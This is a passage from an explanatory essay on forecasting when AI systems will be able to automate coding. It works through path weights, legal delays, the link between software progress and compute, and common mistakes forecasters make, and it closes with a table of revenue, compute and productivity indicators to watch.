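The median doubles because it jumps from one path to another, while the mean rises by only a year. With only three paths, a small change in their weights can move the median a lot. The median stays at 3.5 years until the slow path's weight passes a third, and it reaches 7.2 once that weight passes half. Drawing the growth rate from a continuous range would smooth out the jump. The chance of arrival within five years is a steadier figure to compare.

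With a constant yearly probability, the chance of delay would differ across the three paths, since a longer wait leaves more time for a delay to start. A probability of about 8% a year gives a 25% chance over 3.5 years, compared with 20% on the fast path and 44% on the slow one. This correction raises the mean by only about two weeks.

The assumption about software matters far more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, assumes a weaker link between compute and progress. In its calibration, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, a modelling choice that applies to the period after the Automated Coder. If software growth in the example also changed by only half as much as compute growth in percentage terms, the three waits would be 2.9, 3.5 and 5.9 years, and none would exceed 7 years even with a legal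 delay. The 30% chance of a very long wait therefore depends on software slowing fully in step with compute.

### Where adjustments go wrong

The easiest mistake is counting demand twice. A forecaster might choose the 1.5-fold path because AI companies' sales seem likely to disappoint, then add a year because businesses adopt new technology slowly, even though slow adoption was the reason for the disappointing sales. The extra year on that path would raise the mean in the worked forecast by 0.3 years without adding any information. Subtracting something for weak demand from OpenAI's spending projections would be the same mistake, because they already reflect the sales the company expects.

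Forecasters also tend to treat linked drivers as independent. The table above gives every path the same chance of a legal delay. But if a freeze on data centres frightened investors, the chance of a delay might be 50% on the slow path and about 14% on the others. The overall chance would still be 25% and the mean wait 4.7 years, but the probability of waiting more than eight years would double from 7.5% to 15%. Fast progress could instead alarm governments into acting, in which case delays would fall mostly on the fast path and the range of dates would narrow.

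Software and compute are also linked. If software improved threefold a year regardless of spending, the three waits in the example would range from 3.0 to 5.0 years. If software instead moves in proportion to spending, they range from 2.7 to 7.2 years, a spread more than twice as wide.

People who look for what a forecast has missed usually add only factors that slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists technical limits and energy shortages as possible obstacles, but also notes that AI's contribution to AI research could speed progress up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

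Governments can also accelerate AI. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a federal programme that would spend 0.4% of American output each year on AI research and infrastructure. The median estimate was a 15% chance that the country would adopt it by the end of 2026, the highest of the six policies in the survey. In the worked forecast, a reader who added only factors that slow progress might move the fast path's 25% probability to the middle path. The median would not change and the mean would rise by about two months, but the chance of arrival within three years would drop from 19% to zero.

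Slow adoption of AI is also easy to mistake for slow progress in AI. Most of the economists in the survey expected large advances in AI but little change in economic growth, and these beliefs don't conflict. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms could accelerate while the broad ones that help the rest of the economy lag, perhaps because good data for most jobs is hard to get.

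### What to watch

If laboratories spend a fixed share of their revenue on compute, revenue and spending grow at the same rate, so revenue that less than doubles each year points to the slow path, and revenue that more than quadruples points to the fast one. The thresholds for chip sales are lower, because the leading laboratories can grow faster than the market for a time. The thresholds are all rules of thumb.

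| Indicator | Recent reading | Points to the slow path | Points to the fast path | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion in August 2026, up 3.5-fold since January | Less than doubles in a year | More than quadruples in a year | You and Bye |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $16 billion in 2025, about $50 billion expected in 2026 | Less than doubles in 2027 | More than quadruples in 2027 | Epoch AI |
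| Computing power of AI chips sold | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Below 2-fold | Above 3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Gain in research productivity from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 9% | Falls | Approaches 15% | Cunningham and colleagues |

How far a reading should move the weights depends on how much more likely it is on one path than on another. Suppose revenue less than doubles over a full year, and a forecaster thinks this had a 70% chance on the slow path, 20% on the middle path and 5% on the fast one. Multiplying each chance by the path's weight and rescaling to 100% raises the slow path's weight from 30% to 67% and moves the median to 7.2 years. A weak quarter should move the weights much less. If its chances on the three paths were 40%, 30% and 20%, the slow path's weight would rise only to 39%.

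Revenue needs to be read alongside chip rental prices. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If so, slow revenue growth may only mean that laboratories lack the chips to serve more customers. If chip rental prices fall while revenue growth slows, weak demand is the more likely cause and the slow path deserves more weight.

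Revenue can also rise because a laboratory moves chips from research to customers, which would slow the development of later models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a tracker that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. If revenue rises while the estimate for research stays flat, a forecaster should not treat the extra sales as a sign of faster progress.

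The most useful evidence about software would come from a period when compute growth slows. If software efficiency kept improving as fast as before, a forecaster should shorten the slow path's wait towards 5 years. Laboratories don't publish the data needed to check this. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose the training compute of models released since 2024, and how they divide their research budgets between staff, data and different uses of compute. Existing estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to 10-fold, so a forecaster should wait for several measurements before changing this input.

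The legal change that matters is a rule in force that limits training or covers a large share of planned data-centre capacity. If such a rule raised the probability of a one-year delay in the worked forecast from 25% to 50%, the mean would rise by three months and the median would move from 3.5 to 4.5 years.

Forecasts of the wider economy need a different indicator, the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. Karger and colleagues put it at about 3% in 2024. The economists they surveyed gave a median forecast of 10% for 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario. If the share reaches about 20% before 2029, forecasters would have reason to expect AI's effects on jobs and output sooner, but they should change a forecast of the Automated Coder only if AI companies' revenue also grows faster than expected.
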